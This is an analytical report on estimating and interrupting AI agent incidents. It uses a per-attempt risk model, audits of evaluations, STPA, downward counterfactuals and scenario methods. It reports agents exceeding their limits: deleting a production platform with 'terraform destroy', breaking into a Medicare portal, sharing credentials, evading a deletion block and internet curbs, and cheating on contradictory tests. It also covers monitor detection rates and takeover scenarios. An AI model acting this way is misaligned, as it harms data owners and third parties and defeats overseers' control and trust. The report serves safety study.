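For an effect to occur at the third attempt, the agent must get through two attempts without finishing, each with a chance of 1 − h, and then cause the effect, with a chance of e. Adding up these chances for every attempt from the first to the last gives:

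F(K) = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the work has ended by attempt K. The fraction e ÷ h is the share of endings that are out-of-scope effects, and F(K) approaches this value as K increases.

Suppose an agent has a task that it cannot complete within its limits, so s is 0, and that no monitor is watching, so d is 0 too. At each attempt it has a 5 per cent chance of trying something unauthorised (a = 0.05), which succeeds 40 per cent of the time (b = 0.4), and a 3 per cent chance of stopping safely (g = 0.03). Then e is 0.02 and h is 0.05. With a budget of 20 attempts:

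F(20) = (0.02 ÷ 0.05) × (1 − 0.95²⁰) = 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.26

A 2 per cent risk per attempt has become a 26 per cent risk over the whole task. The table shows how different changes would affect it:

| Change | Out-of-scope effect within 20 attempts | Safe stop | Still working after 20 | Out-of-scope effect with no limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 38% | 36% | 40% |
| Halve b | 14% | 42% | 44% | 25% |
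| Double g | 20% | 61% | 19% | 25% |
| Halve a and double g | 11% | 66% | 23% | 14% |

Halving b, for instance by removing stray passwords from the environment, nearly halves the risk. Halving a has the same effect, because a and b affect the risk only through their product. Doubling the chance of a safe stop reduces the risk less, because it reduces the number of attempts but leaves the 2 per cent risk at each attempt unchanged.

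But much of the advantage of halving b over doubling g comes from delaying effects. When b is halved, 44 per cent of agents are still working after 20 attempts, compared with 19 per cent when g is doubled, and those agents can still cause an effect if somebody lets them continue. After 100 attempts, the risk is about 25 per cent in both cases. An operator who runs agents for days at a time should therefore value safe stopping more highly than the results for 20 attempts suggest.

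The formula can also give the largest number of attempts that keeps the risk below a chosen limit. For a limit of 10 per cent, the original agent could make five attempts. Halving b would raise this to twelve, but doubling g would raise it only to six.

The risk depends heavily on whether the task can be completed. If the original agent had a 50 per cent chance of finishing the task at each attempt, its risk would fall from 26 to about 4 per cent. It would be just as willing to break the rules, but it would usually finish the task first.

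Running many agents raises the risk further. If ten agents like the original each have 20 attempts and act independently, the chance that at least one causes an effect is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95 per cent. But agents that share tools or a faulty environment are not independent. Bouke shows that the chance could then be anywhere from the risk for one agent to ten times that risk, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. Agents that share what they learn could also change a, b and g, as may have happened in the July intrusion when agents passed credentials to each other.

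### The constant-hazard assumption

The short formula holds only if s, g, e and d are the same at every attempt. There are good reasons to doubt this constant-hazard assumption for AI agents. An agent that has failed ten times within its limits may become more willing to look outside them. It may learn from a blocked attempt where the next one is more likely to succeed. It may also behave differently if it knows its budget is running out. Bouke cites research in which agents tried more shortcuts as they received more rounds of feedback.

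A short test can be badly misleading if the hazards change from one attempt to the next. Suppose the agent's chance of trying something unauthorised is 1 per cent in each of the first ten attempts and 9 per cent in each of the next ten, and the other numbers stay as they were. A developer who tested only the first ten attempts and assumed constant hazards would predict a 6 per cent risk over 20 attempts, when the real risk would be about 23 per cent. Bouke therefore also gives a longer formula that adds up a separate chance for each attempt, but using it requires records of what agents did at each one.

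The division of e into a and b also needs care, because each depends on both the agent and its environment. An agent may be more likely to try a route it can see is open, so a can rise when the environment's safeguards weaken. And b depends on which route the agent chooses. If a company blocks the easiest route, a skilled agent may move to another, and b may fall by less than the company expected. Bouke acknowledges this and treats the division as a way of measuring behaviour in a given setting, not as proof of what caused it.

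Even so, the division can explain why similar agents produce different results. Bouke cites a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent. In another study, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs, or 92 per cent, but its environment stopped most of the attempts and it succeeded in three runs, or 12 per cent. Someone who saw only the success rates might conclude that the second model was better behaved, although it attempted prohibited actions at least as often. Success rates are therefore a poor guide to what an agent would do in an environment with weaker safeguards.

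An experiment can also hold b fixed. In Ying and colleagues' simulations, every forbidden action that was available worked, so b was 1. When the researchers restored the missing rules, violations fell from 62 per cent to zero. Because b had not changed, a must have fallen.

Evidence on safe stopping is harder to interpret. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave OpenAI's GPT-5 programming tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 54 per cent of them, but on only 9 per cent when it could flag a task for a person to review. This fall suggests that many agents cheat because they have no acceptable way to give up. But Bouke points out that the test did not record how often the model used the option, so the option could have increased g, reduced a or both.

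### What incident reports and evaluations record

Bouke audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of AI agents, dated from January 2025 to September 2026, to see whether published evidence could supply these numbers. Here, an evaluation is a test or study in which an agent acts over several steps.

The incident reports are nearly useless for estimating b because they don't count attempts that safeguards blocked, which seldom get reported. The environment allowed an out-of-scope effect in all 20 incidents where one was possible. The other two of the 22 incidents were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the test. In the nuclear programme's terms, the reports list failures but not how many times the safeguard was called on.

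The reports give more information about the conditions in which agents exceeded their limits. Nineteen of the 22 incidents involved an open connection out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. In six, the agent could not have completed its task within its limits, and nine reports do not make clear whether it could have. Agents continued instead of stopping in 13 incidents, and five reports do not mention stopping. In one of the remaining cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command that did not work, then tried to give up seven more times. In the probability model, the agent's chance of stopping safely was zero because of the test software, even though it was trying to stop.

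Bouke also uses figures that OpenAI published about the July intrusion to compare tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved with the rest. The unsolved tasks were about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' unauthorised message board. Impossible tasks may make agents more willing to break rules, but agents probably also worked longer on tasks they could not solve, which gave them more chances to use the board. In the worked example, with a and b held constant, the risk was about seven times as high for a task the agent could never finish as for one it could usually finish in a few attempts. The figure of 47 combines both effects, and OpenAI has not published the number of attempts needed to separate them.

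The evaluations could in principle do better, since researchers control the environment and can record every attempt. In practice, most leave out something essential:

| What the 102 evaluations recorded | Number |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect, or a result that passed a test by breaking its rules | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these as outcomes in their own right | 20 |
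| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Step-by-step records released to the public, at least in part | 26 |
| Everything the model needs | 0 |

Seventy-nine evaluations did not separate agents that ran out of attempts from agents that failed, although an agent that ran out might have caused an effect on its next attempt and one that had given up would not. Ninety did not report whether the agents knew their budget. The evaluations also defined an attempt in 17 different ways, from a single tool use to a minute of running time, so a 2 per cent risk per attempt in one cannot be compared with a 2 per cent risk in another.

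Some of these counts depend on judgement. Two people who independently read the same incident reports agreed in only 55 per cent of cases on whether the task could be completed. Most disagreements arose because one reader inferred an answer and the other did not. The criteria are also Bouke's own, and most of the evaluations were designed to answer other questions. But no evaluation recorded everything, even when every unclear answer is counted in the evaluation's favour. The closest was a study of 840 runs, which recorded both blocked attempts and spent budgets but not safe stopping.

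### From an unauthorised effect to harm

Bouke's model ends at the first out-of-scope effect, so it counts an agent that reads a public web page without permission the same as one that destroys a hospital's records or one that notices its mistake and repairs it. Nuclear analysts face a milder version of this problem. Core damage does not necessarily injure anyone, so they can separately calculate how often large amounts of radioactive material would escape.

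To estimate the risk of harm, an analyst also needs c, the chance that an out-of-scope effect harms someone. The overall risk is then F(K) × c. For the agent in the worked example, about one run in 400 would be harmful if c were 1 per cent, and about one in eight if c were 50 per cent. That difference is far larger than the effect of halving a or b, so uncertainty about c can matter more than the precision of the earlier estimates.

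The precursor method suggests how to break c down. In the invented case of the coding agent that deleted a folder, the analyst would treat the deletion as certain and ask what could still have prevented permanent loss. If the backup had a one in twenty chance of failing and, if that happened, the company had a fifty-fifty chance of finding another copy, the chance of permanent loss was 2.5 per cent. The company could measure how often backups fail without waiting for another deletion, by regularly trying to restore them, much as nuclear plants test their pumps.

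Safeguards that appear separate can also fail together. If the agent's account had permission to delete the backup and every other copy, one mistaken command could have removed them all, and the estimate of 2.5 per cent would be much too low. Nuclear analysts call this a common-cause failure and adjust their models for it. The adjustment is harder for AI agents because an agent may look for a weakness that several safeguards share.

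Other parts of c depend on people outside the company's control, such as a maintainer who might accept a malicious change, and real incidents provide little data on these parts. The 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test caused no known harm, but they were not independent trials. Even if they had been, the chance of harm per action could have been as high as about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The record that Bouke proposes for future tests and incidents would help a little because it includes an entry for whether anyone detected the effect, reversed it or stopped the agent afterwards, but it has no entry for who was harmed.

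## Extending a real sequence of events into a scenario

Analysts can estimate the chance of a step only if they have thought of it. The NRC drew its event tree for Davis-Besse only after it had learned from the Three Mile Island accident which step to include. To find such steps before an accident, analysts extend a real sequence of events into a scenario.

Scenario planning grew out of military strategy. In the 1950s Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and proceed, because there was no real one to study. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell adapted the technique for business. In some of their scenarios, oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped, while in others supply kept up with demand. When prices did jump in 1973, Shell's managers had already discussed what they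 would do.

Planners write several scenarios because a company that prepares for a single predicted future is unprepared if the prediction is wrong. Managers can then check whether a plan would work in every scenario. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, adds that scenarios suit problems where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, so more data would not produce a reliable probability. It does not estimate how likely any of its five scenarios is.

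### Downward counterfactuals

A downward counterfactual is an account of how a past event could have turned out worse. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeler at the risk company RMS, borrowed the term from psychology. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (2017), he argues that insurers treat the past as fixed, although it is only one of the ways events could have gone. People tend to imagine how a disaster could have gone better, and they seldom investigate lucky escapes.

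*Reimagining history* (2017), a report by Woo and two colleagues for the insurance market Lloyd's of London, collects many examples. In February 2013, a blizzard drove a four-foot storm surge into Boston at low tide. The surge had about a one in six chance of arriving at high tide, when it would have caused a once-in-a-hundred-years flood. In February 2016, hackers inside the computers of Bangladesh's central bank asked the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million. The Reserve Bank paid $101 million, then refused a payment to a bank on Jupiter Street because an oil tanker called Jupiter was on a sanctions list. In each case, changing one condition makes the loss far larger, but only the probability of the different tide can be calculated.

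Woo (2019), in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, turns the idea into a procedure. An analyst starts with a real event and looks for a change that would have made the loss perhaps 10 per cent worse. She then looks for changes that would have made it worse still, until she runs out of plausible ones. Woo recommends doing this in a group, with each person adding a change in turn. Twenty-eight people from six countries tried it in Singapore in August 2019. For a 2016 earthquake in Ecuador, one change they made was to remove the government's decision to call in the army, which had helped.

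Woo's most striking example is the attack on New York of 11 September 2001, which he reaches in four steps:

1. In October 1999, an EgyptAir pilot deliberately crashed a flight from New York into the Atlantic.
2. He could have crashed near the coast and also killed people in boats.
3. He could have crashed just after take-off and killed people in Queens, a part of New York City.
4. He could have turned back and flown into a skyscraper. Hijackers in 1994 had planned something similar with an Air France plane and the Eiffel Tower.

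This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because Woo already knew which attack the sequence had to end in. If each of the three changes had ten plausible alternatives, there would be a thousand sequences, and an analyst in 1999 would have had little reason to pick this one. The last change also differs in kind, because it alters what the pilot is trying to do, while the earlier ones only move the crash. Woo replies that, according to an aide, Osama bin Laden had the idea after hearing of the EgyptAir crash. If so, someone could conceive of the attack beforehand, but an insurer might not have ranked it above the other possibilities.

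Hurricane Ivan is a better example. In September 2004, forecasters at one stage gave it a 25 per cent chance of staying on course for New Orleans, but it turned away. Hurricane Katrina devastated the city a year later. Forecasters had estimated the probability of the worse outcome before anyone knew about Katrina, so that outcome was not chosen in hindsight.

### The deletion of a course platform

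Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes how a coding agent deleted the DataTalks.Club course platform on 26 February 2026. He was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. It builds anything that is in the user's plans but not in this file, and the command "terraform destroy" removes everything listed in the file.

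Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. When he started work at about 10 p.m., the state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to build a second copy of it. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

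Grigorev told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletion with its current method and would run "terraform destroy" instead, which it said would be cleaner and simpler. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it.

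By about 11 p.m. the platform was gone, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The command had also deleted every automatic backup that Grigorev could see. At about 12:30 a.m. Amazon's support staff found a copy on their side that he couldn't see. They restored it about a day after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues almost certainly include this deletion among the costly incidents in their study. Public records differ on how it ended. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* mentions the restored backup, but the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, describes the data as lost. An analyst who relied on the OECD's entry might mistake permanent loss for the real outcome, when it is the nearest downward counterfactual.

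That counterfactual requires only that Amazon had no copy. Grigorev did not know that Amazon had one. He expected to lose the older courses for good without it, and was already planning how to rescue the one still running. Another case supports this change. Google's Antigravity erased a user's drive, and the user may have permanently lost years of photographs. We can only guess how often a cloud company happens to hold a spare copy.

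Wider permissions would have put more at risk. If the same Terraform setup had also managed other organisations' systems, and the old state file had listed them, the command would have deleted those too. Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage after an agent deleted and rebuilt an environment, which suggests that an agent with enough access can seriously disrupt a large company's services. The effect of narrower permissions is less clear. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, which blocks such commands, though he notes that someone can deliberately disable it. It is not known whether this agent would have done so. One agent in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues found another way to delete files after recognising that it was blocked, but Grigorev's agent had announced what it was about to do.

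Finding the outage later might have made little difference. Grigorev found the platform down soon after the command finished, when there was nothing left to stop. If he had gone to bed instead, students would have had a longer outage, but the data would have been in greater danger only if Amazon's copy was due to expire, which is conjecture. Time to detection matters much more when an agent is still acting. In the July 2026 intrusion, for example, OpenAI's agents were still reading stored secrets after the first alert about their activity.

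Changing the type of system makes the outcome much worse, but this change has the least support. Suppose the platform had held a hospital's patient records. There is good evidence that computer failures disrupt hospital care, because the ransomware WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel appointments in May 2017. (RMS's *reimagining history counterfactual risk analysis* (2017) also gives a downward counterfactual for WannaCry, in which the worldwide loss might have been ten times higher if it had spread before Microsoft released a fix that March.) But it is conjecture that a hospital would let a coding agent delete its live records with one person watching late at night.

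Changing one condition at a time makes it clear which change caused each extra loss. Woo's search lets changes accumulate, and their probabilities are then hard to combine because several changes may share a cause, as when safeguards fail together. For example, a company that never tests its backups may also be careless with permissions.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A search that starts from one event can miss dangers that had no part in it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Mylius applied to an AI company's research agent, starts instead from how people and machines control one another. It has four steps, which fit Grigorev's case as follows:

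1. **List the losses and hazards.** The loss is the students' work. The hazard is that a clean-up command can reach the live platform. Reversing the hazard gives a rule for the system to meet: no clean-up command may reach the live platform.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. Grigorev instructs the agent and can stop it, the agent runs Terraform, and Terraform changes the infrastructure. Information returns through Terraform's lists of planned changes, the agent's messages and Amazon's control panel.
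3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could create a hazard.
4. **Write loss scenarios.** These explain why someone would give an unsafe command, or why a safe one would not take effect.

The third step is the core of the method. All four kinds of unsafe control action occurred that night:

| Kind | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that safety requires | Grigorev does not stop the agent when it announces "terraform destroy" |
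| Someone gives a command that creates a hazard | The agent runs "terraform destroy" with a state file that lists the live platform |
| A command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Grigorev cancels the first operation after some duplicates exist, and hands over the old folder before the agent has finished deleting them |
| A command stays in force for too long or too short a time | The agent keeps its permission to run commands without review after the first warning sign |

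For the fourth step, the main explanation is that Grigorev thought the command covered only the duplicates. In STPA, a controller's understanding of what it controls is called its process model. Grigorev's process model was wrong from the moment the agent replaced the state file, and nothing he looked at before the deletion corrected it. No component had broken. Terraform deleted what its list contained, and the agent ran the command it had announced. Mylius considers the ability to explain such accidents an advantage of STPA over methods that look mainly for broken parts.

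The analysis also reveals a danger that a downward counterfactual could easily miss. While he waited for Amazon, Grigorev had created a new, empty database. After the restoration, he had to delete it without confusing it with the real one. Finishing the recovery therefore required the same kind of command that had caused the disaster, one that removes something temporary next to something valuable.

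The 2025 studies of frontier AI found many causes that are not technical. Mylius examined how a research agent might send an AI company's confidential code to outsiders. In one loss scenario, staff detect an attempt but delay switching the agent off because they have urgent research to finish. In another, a safeguard fails because of a bug and nobody checks whether it worked. In a third, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve something suspicious. Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a safety argument for the same situation and concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. This was a weak test, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. The company was also imaginary, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

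The method has a better record with ordinary software. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. According to Google, doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to compile a general list of causes for analysts to check against their own systems. For example, people may recognise that they should switch a system off but refuse because they depend on it. Officials may relax a safeguard after a quiet period that was due to luck. Operators may overestimate or underestimate an AI system's abilities. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent because AI systems can act much faster than the people supervising them.

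Like Stix and colleagues, they expect weaknesses to build up long before an event triggers a failure. Grigorev's case fits this description. Before he started work that night, he had merged two projects, left the state file on another computer and never fully tested his backups. A chronology that began at 10 p.m. would omit these weaknesses.

Barrett and colleagues tried their list of causes on one hypothetical system, in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found that many applied. They limited the study to a simple structure in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and did not cover agents that interact with each other. The study therefore leaves out much of what happened in the July intrusion. Neither study compared analysts who used STPA with analysts who didn't, so it is uncertain how much the method adds to careful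 thought about the same system.

### Exercises and written narratives

In a tabletop exercise, people who might have to manage a crisis talk through an invented one. A facilitator describes the opening situation, the participants decide what to do with the information they have, and the facilitator then announces the next development. The Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises on loss of control in April and June 2025 and drew on them for its warning levels.

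The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the three people who wrote those levels, gives a simpler boundary between Level 3 and Level 4 than their published criteria do. Ritika Verma, one of the three, says the boundary depends on whether people could in theory still reverse what is happening. Exercises are a good way to show how hard this is to judge during a crisis. Grigorev's data was recoverable all along, but he did not know this between 11 p.m. and 12:30 a.m. A facilitator could pause the story there and ask participants whom they would call, what they would tell the students, and whether they would let the agent help with repairs.

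The participants' answers would be evidence about people and organisations but not about AI systems, because the facilitator decides what the AI system does. An exercise also cannot settle whether loss of control happens gradually, because the facilitator sets the pace.

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a story in dated instalments about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company builds a series of AI agents, each of which speeds up the research behind the next. In the autumn of 2027, its staff find evidence that the latest agent, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese competitor close behind. The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone.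 In the other, the committee slows down, OpenBrain builds systems that people can supervise, and a small group ends up with enormous power.

The dates make the story unusually easy to check, and people have already graded its early predictions. The dates also require an explanation of how one stage leads to the next in the time available. But the split draws attention to a single dramatic decision. In Grigorev's case the important choices were small, and he made some of them before there was any sign of trouble.

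The Government Office for Science combines uncertainties instead of following one chain of events. For its first scenarios, prepared in 2023, it chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. After it removed the incoherent ones, 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has entirely new text and six uncertainties, including whether AI will remain controllable.

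In one of the new scenarios, Slow Burn, AI progress slows. Agents sometimes surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents, but the consequences are limited. In another, Take-Off, the leading AIs outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. After a race between the United States and China in which safety came second, these AIs have significant control over critical systems and hidden goals that they acquired in training.

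The deletion of Grigorev's platform is consistent with both scenarios, so an analyst can learn little from such an incident, however alarming, about which scenario is more likely. She would learn more from events that are more likely in one scenario than in the other, such as an AI system concealing a goal for months while its operators give it wider access.

The methods differ in what they contribute to an account of escalation:

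| Method | Stages | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Downward counterfactuals | A few steps beyond a real event, in order of increasing loss | The precautions and lucky accidents that limited the loss |
| STPA | No fixed order | Every command that someone could give, withhold or mistime |
| Tabletop exercises | Whatever the facilitator has planned | What people decide when they know only part of the situation |
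| *AI 2027* | A full sequence with dates | One main decision and its two results |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Mainly conditions in 2030 | Left open, so that policymakers can test their own |

These methods work better together than separately. STPA could produce the list of choices for Grigorev's case, a downward counterfactual could put the worst of them in order, and an exercise could check whether real staff would notice the warning signs. *AI Scenarios 2030* would add a description of how the surroundings might change, which the others lack. For example, the same deletion would do more damage in a world where hospitals and power companies had handed their infrastructure to agents.

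### Unsupported steps in a vivid story

The main objection to scenarios is that a vivid story can hide an unsupported step. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave higher figures, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier to believe.

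A long scenario is particularly likely to mislead readers, who may find every step believable and conclude that the ending is likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. A vague scenario can be just as misleading, because it can leave out the doubtful step. Apollo Research's review found only 12 published scenarios concrete enough to estimate their cost.

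Analysts can reply by labelling each link. A link is observed if it has happened in a real case, tested if researchers have produced it in an experiment, and assumed if neither is true. For example, suppose a hospital's contractor uses an agent to remove duplicate servers, and the agent deletes the patient records:

| Link | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital allows the agent to delete live infrastructure | Assumed | |
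| The agent's summary of its work omits the order to leave live systems alone, and it deletes one | Tested | Ying and colleagues' simulations, in which agents often broke rules that their summaries left out |
| The same command deletes the backups | Observed | Grigorev's platform |
| Nobody has another copy | Assumed | Amazon did have one in Grigorev's case |
| Staff cancel or delay treatment | Observed | WannaCry, which did not involve an AI agent |

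The labels make the weak points easy to find and help the hospital decide what to do next. It could check the first link by looking at its contractor's permissions, and the fourth by trying to restore its records from a separate copy.

The labels "observed" and "assumed" don't show how likely a link is, since an observed link can be rare and an assumed one almost certain. The label "observed" also doesn't show how well two links fit together. Grigorev's backups disappeared because the cloud service deleted them along with the database, and a hospital that stores its backups elsewhere would not lose them this way. The scenario depends on the chance that each link follows from all the earlier ones, which no single case in the table provides. An analyst should therefore also label the fit between links, nearly all of which is assumed in this example.

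The same exercise is harder for stories about severe loss of control. The later links in *AI 2027* and Take-Off depend on AI systems more capable than any in the incident record, so most of them are assumed and will stay that way for some time. Earlier links can change label sooner. A link in which hundreds of agents join an attack that their operator has not authorised would have been labelled "assumed" when *AI 2027* came out, but it has counted as "observed" since July 2026.

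## Where the escalation could still be stopped, and by whom

An analyst who has a sequence of events, real or imagined, can look for places where somebody could have broken it. A decision point is a moment at which a person, organisation or system could have acted to stop the progression. After an accident it is easy to list dozens of them, since almost anything could have gone differently. The list is more useful if the analyst keeps only the moments at which one party had all of the following:

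- information: enough evidence to see that something was wrong;
- authority: the right to act without permission from somebody it could not reach;
- means: a way of acting that worked;
- time: long enough to finish acting before the outcome was settled.

In the invented case of the coding agent, the permission software blocked a deletion at 14:02, and the agent deleted the folder another way at 14:05. The engineer had the authority and the means to stop the agent, but she didn't know about the block, so 14:02 was not a decision point for her. It would have been one if the block had triggered an alert and she could have responded within three minutes. At 14:45 she passed all four tests, but by then she could only limit the harm by restoring the files.

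A decision point therefore opens when the party has all the information, authority and means it needs to act, and closes when acting can no longer change the outcome. The chance to prevent harm usually closes at a different time from the chance to limit it, so an analyst should record both times.

### The agent stops itself

An AI agent can often stop before anyone else knows there is a problem, because it has a record of its own actions and needs nobody's permission to do less. But it may lack the means to stop, since many agents run in software that offers no acceptable way to give up on a task.

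*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested how much letting models flag a task for a person reduces cheating on programming tasks with contradictory tests. Flagging a task ended the run immediately. On the harder of the study's two sets of tasks, this option cut cheating from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for OpenAI's o3, but it made much less difference for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

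Clear instructions can also help. On the easier set, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under one of the looser prompts and 1 per cent under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated a third of the time. The harder tasks already used a version of the strict prompt, so the exit reduced cheating further than the instruction alone did.

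An agent that is offered an exit may give up on a task it could have finished. Zhong and colleagues found only a small loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks and recommend offering the option. However, they tested 2025 models on programming tests, where cheating harms nobody. There is little later evidence for comparison, because most of the evaluations in Bouke's audit did not record safe stopping separately. The exit also has to work, unlike the abort command that did not work for the early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

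### The operator halts the run

The people running an agent nearly always have the authority to stop it, and usually the means, but they tend to lack information. AISI stopped its hacking tests within about an hour of noticing unusual data, but by then the agents had approached real people and organisations.

AI monitors that read agents' transcripts can supply some of the missing information. Zhong and colleagues found that the monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on easier tasks, but only 42 to 65 per cent on harder ones, where agents worked across many files. An operator who relied on these monitors alone would miss at least a third of the cheating on the tasks most like real software projects.

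People can also make the wrong decision at a point that passes all four tests. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced an alert to the hacking test and could have stopped the test, but on-call staff advised that this was unnecessary. Better monitoring would not have changed that decision, but a written rule about when to halt a test might have, provided it did not also halt a great many harmless ones.

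### The developer restricts or withdraws the model

A developer can stop training a model, limit what the public version does, or withdraw it. The developer loses most of this power once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then run a copy. The pauses of August and September 2026 applied to work the companies still controlled.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. The pause followed the intrusion into Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations. It halted external hacking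 evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September it had said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, which covers nearly everything an agent does. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), links it instead to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and the pause still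 appeared to be in place in early October. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

All of these pauses came after an incident, so they could only prevent the next one. Whether they do depends on what the company fixes during the pause. According to Press Trust of India, the agent that set off the September pause did so about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of prevention, because the evidence came from tests and the model was not yet public.

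### Warning the people affected: the Medicare portal

Once an agent has entered an organisation's systems, that organisation needs to be warned, because a pause will not help it. In one case, the warning took nearly twelve weeks to arrive.

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the model turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It broke in, ran commands, copied internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found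 no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what followed, with unusually exact times from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Times of day in the table are Australian eastern time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June UTC (19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. in Canberra) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
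| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | After a weekend, staff start to verify the weakness and strengthen the system |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |

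Sources differ slightly on the dates. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts OpenAI's discovery on 11 August. It also gives the delay before notification as 84 days, counting from the UTC date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was just under 83 days. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the incident and another 29 to decide what to say.

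The four tests give different results for each party:

| Decision | Information | Authority | Means | Time | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops after the first agency's site blocks it | Yes | Yes | Unknown: it may have had no accepted way to give up | Yes | Prevention |
| OpenAI halts the run on 18 June | No | Yes | Yes | An hour at most | Prevention, or a shorter intrusion |
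| OpenAI warns Services Australia on 12 August | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limitation |
| Services Australia closes the weakness from 11 September | Partial at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limitation |
| Ministers act from 19 September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too late for this intrusion | Prevention of later cases |

OpenAI's failure to warn in August is the only row before September that clearly passes every test. A warning then could not have undone the intrusion, but it would have closed the weakness in the portal about a month sooner. During that month, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. If nobody did, the delay did little direct damage, but OpenAI could not have known that while it waited.

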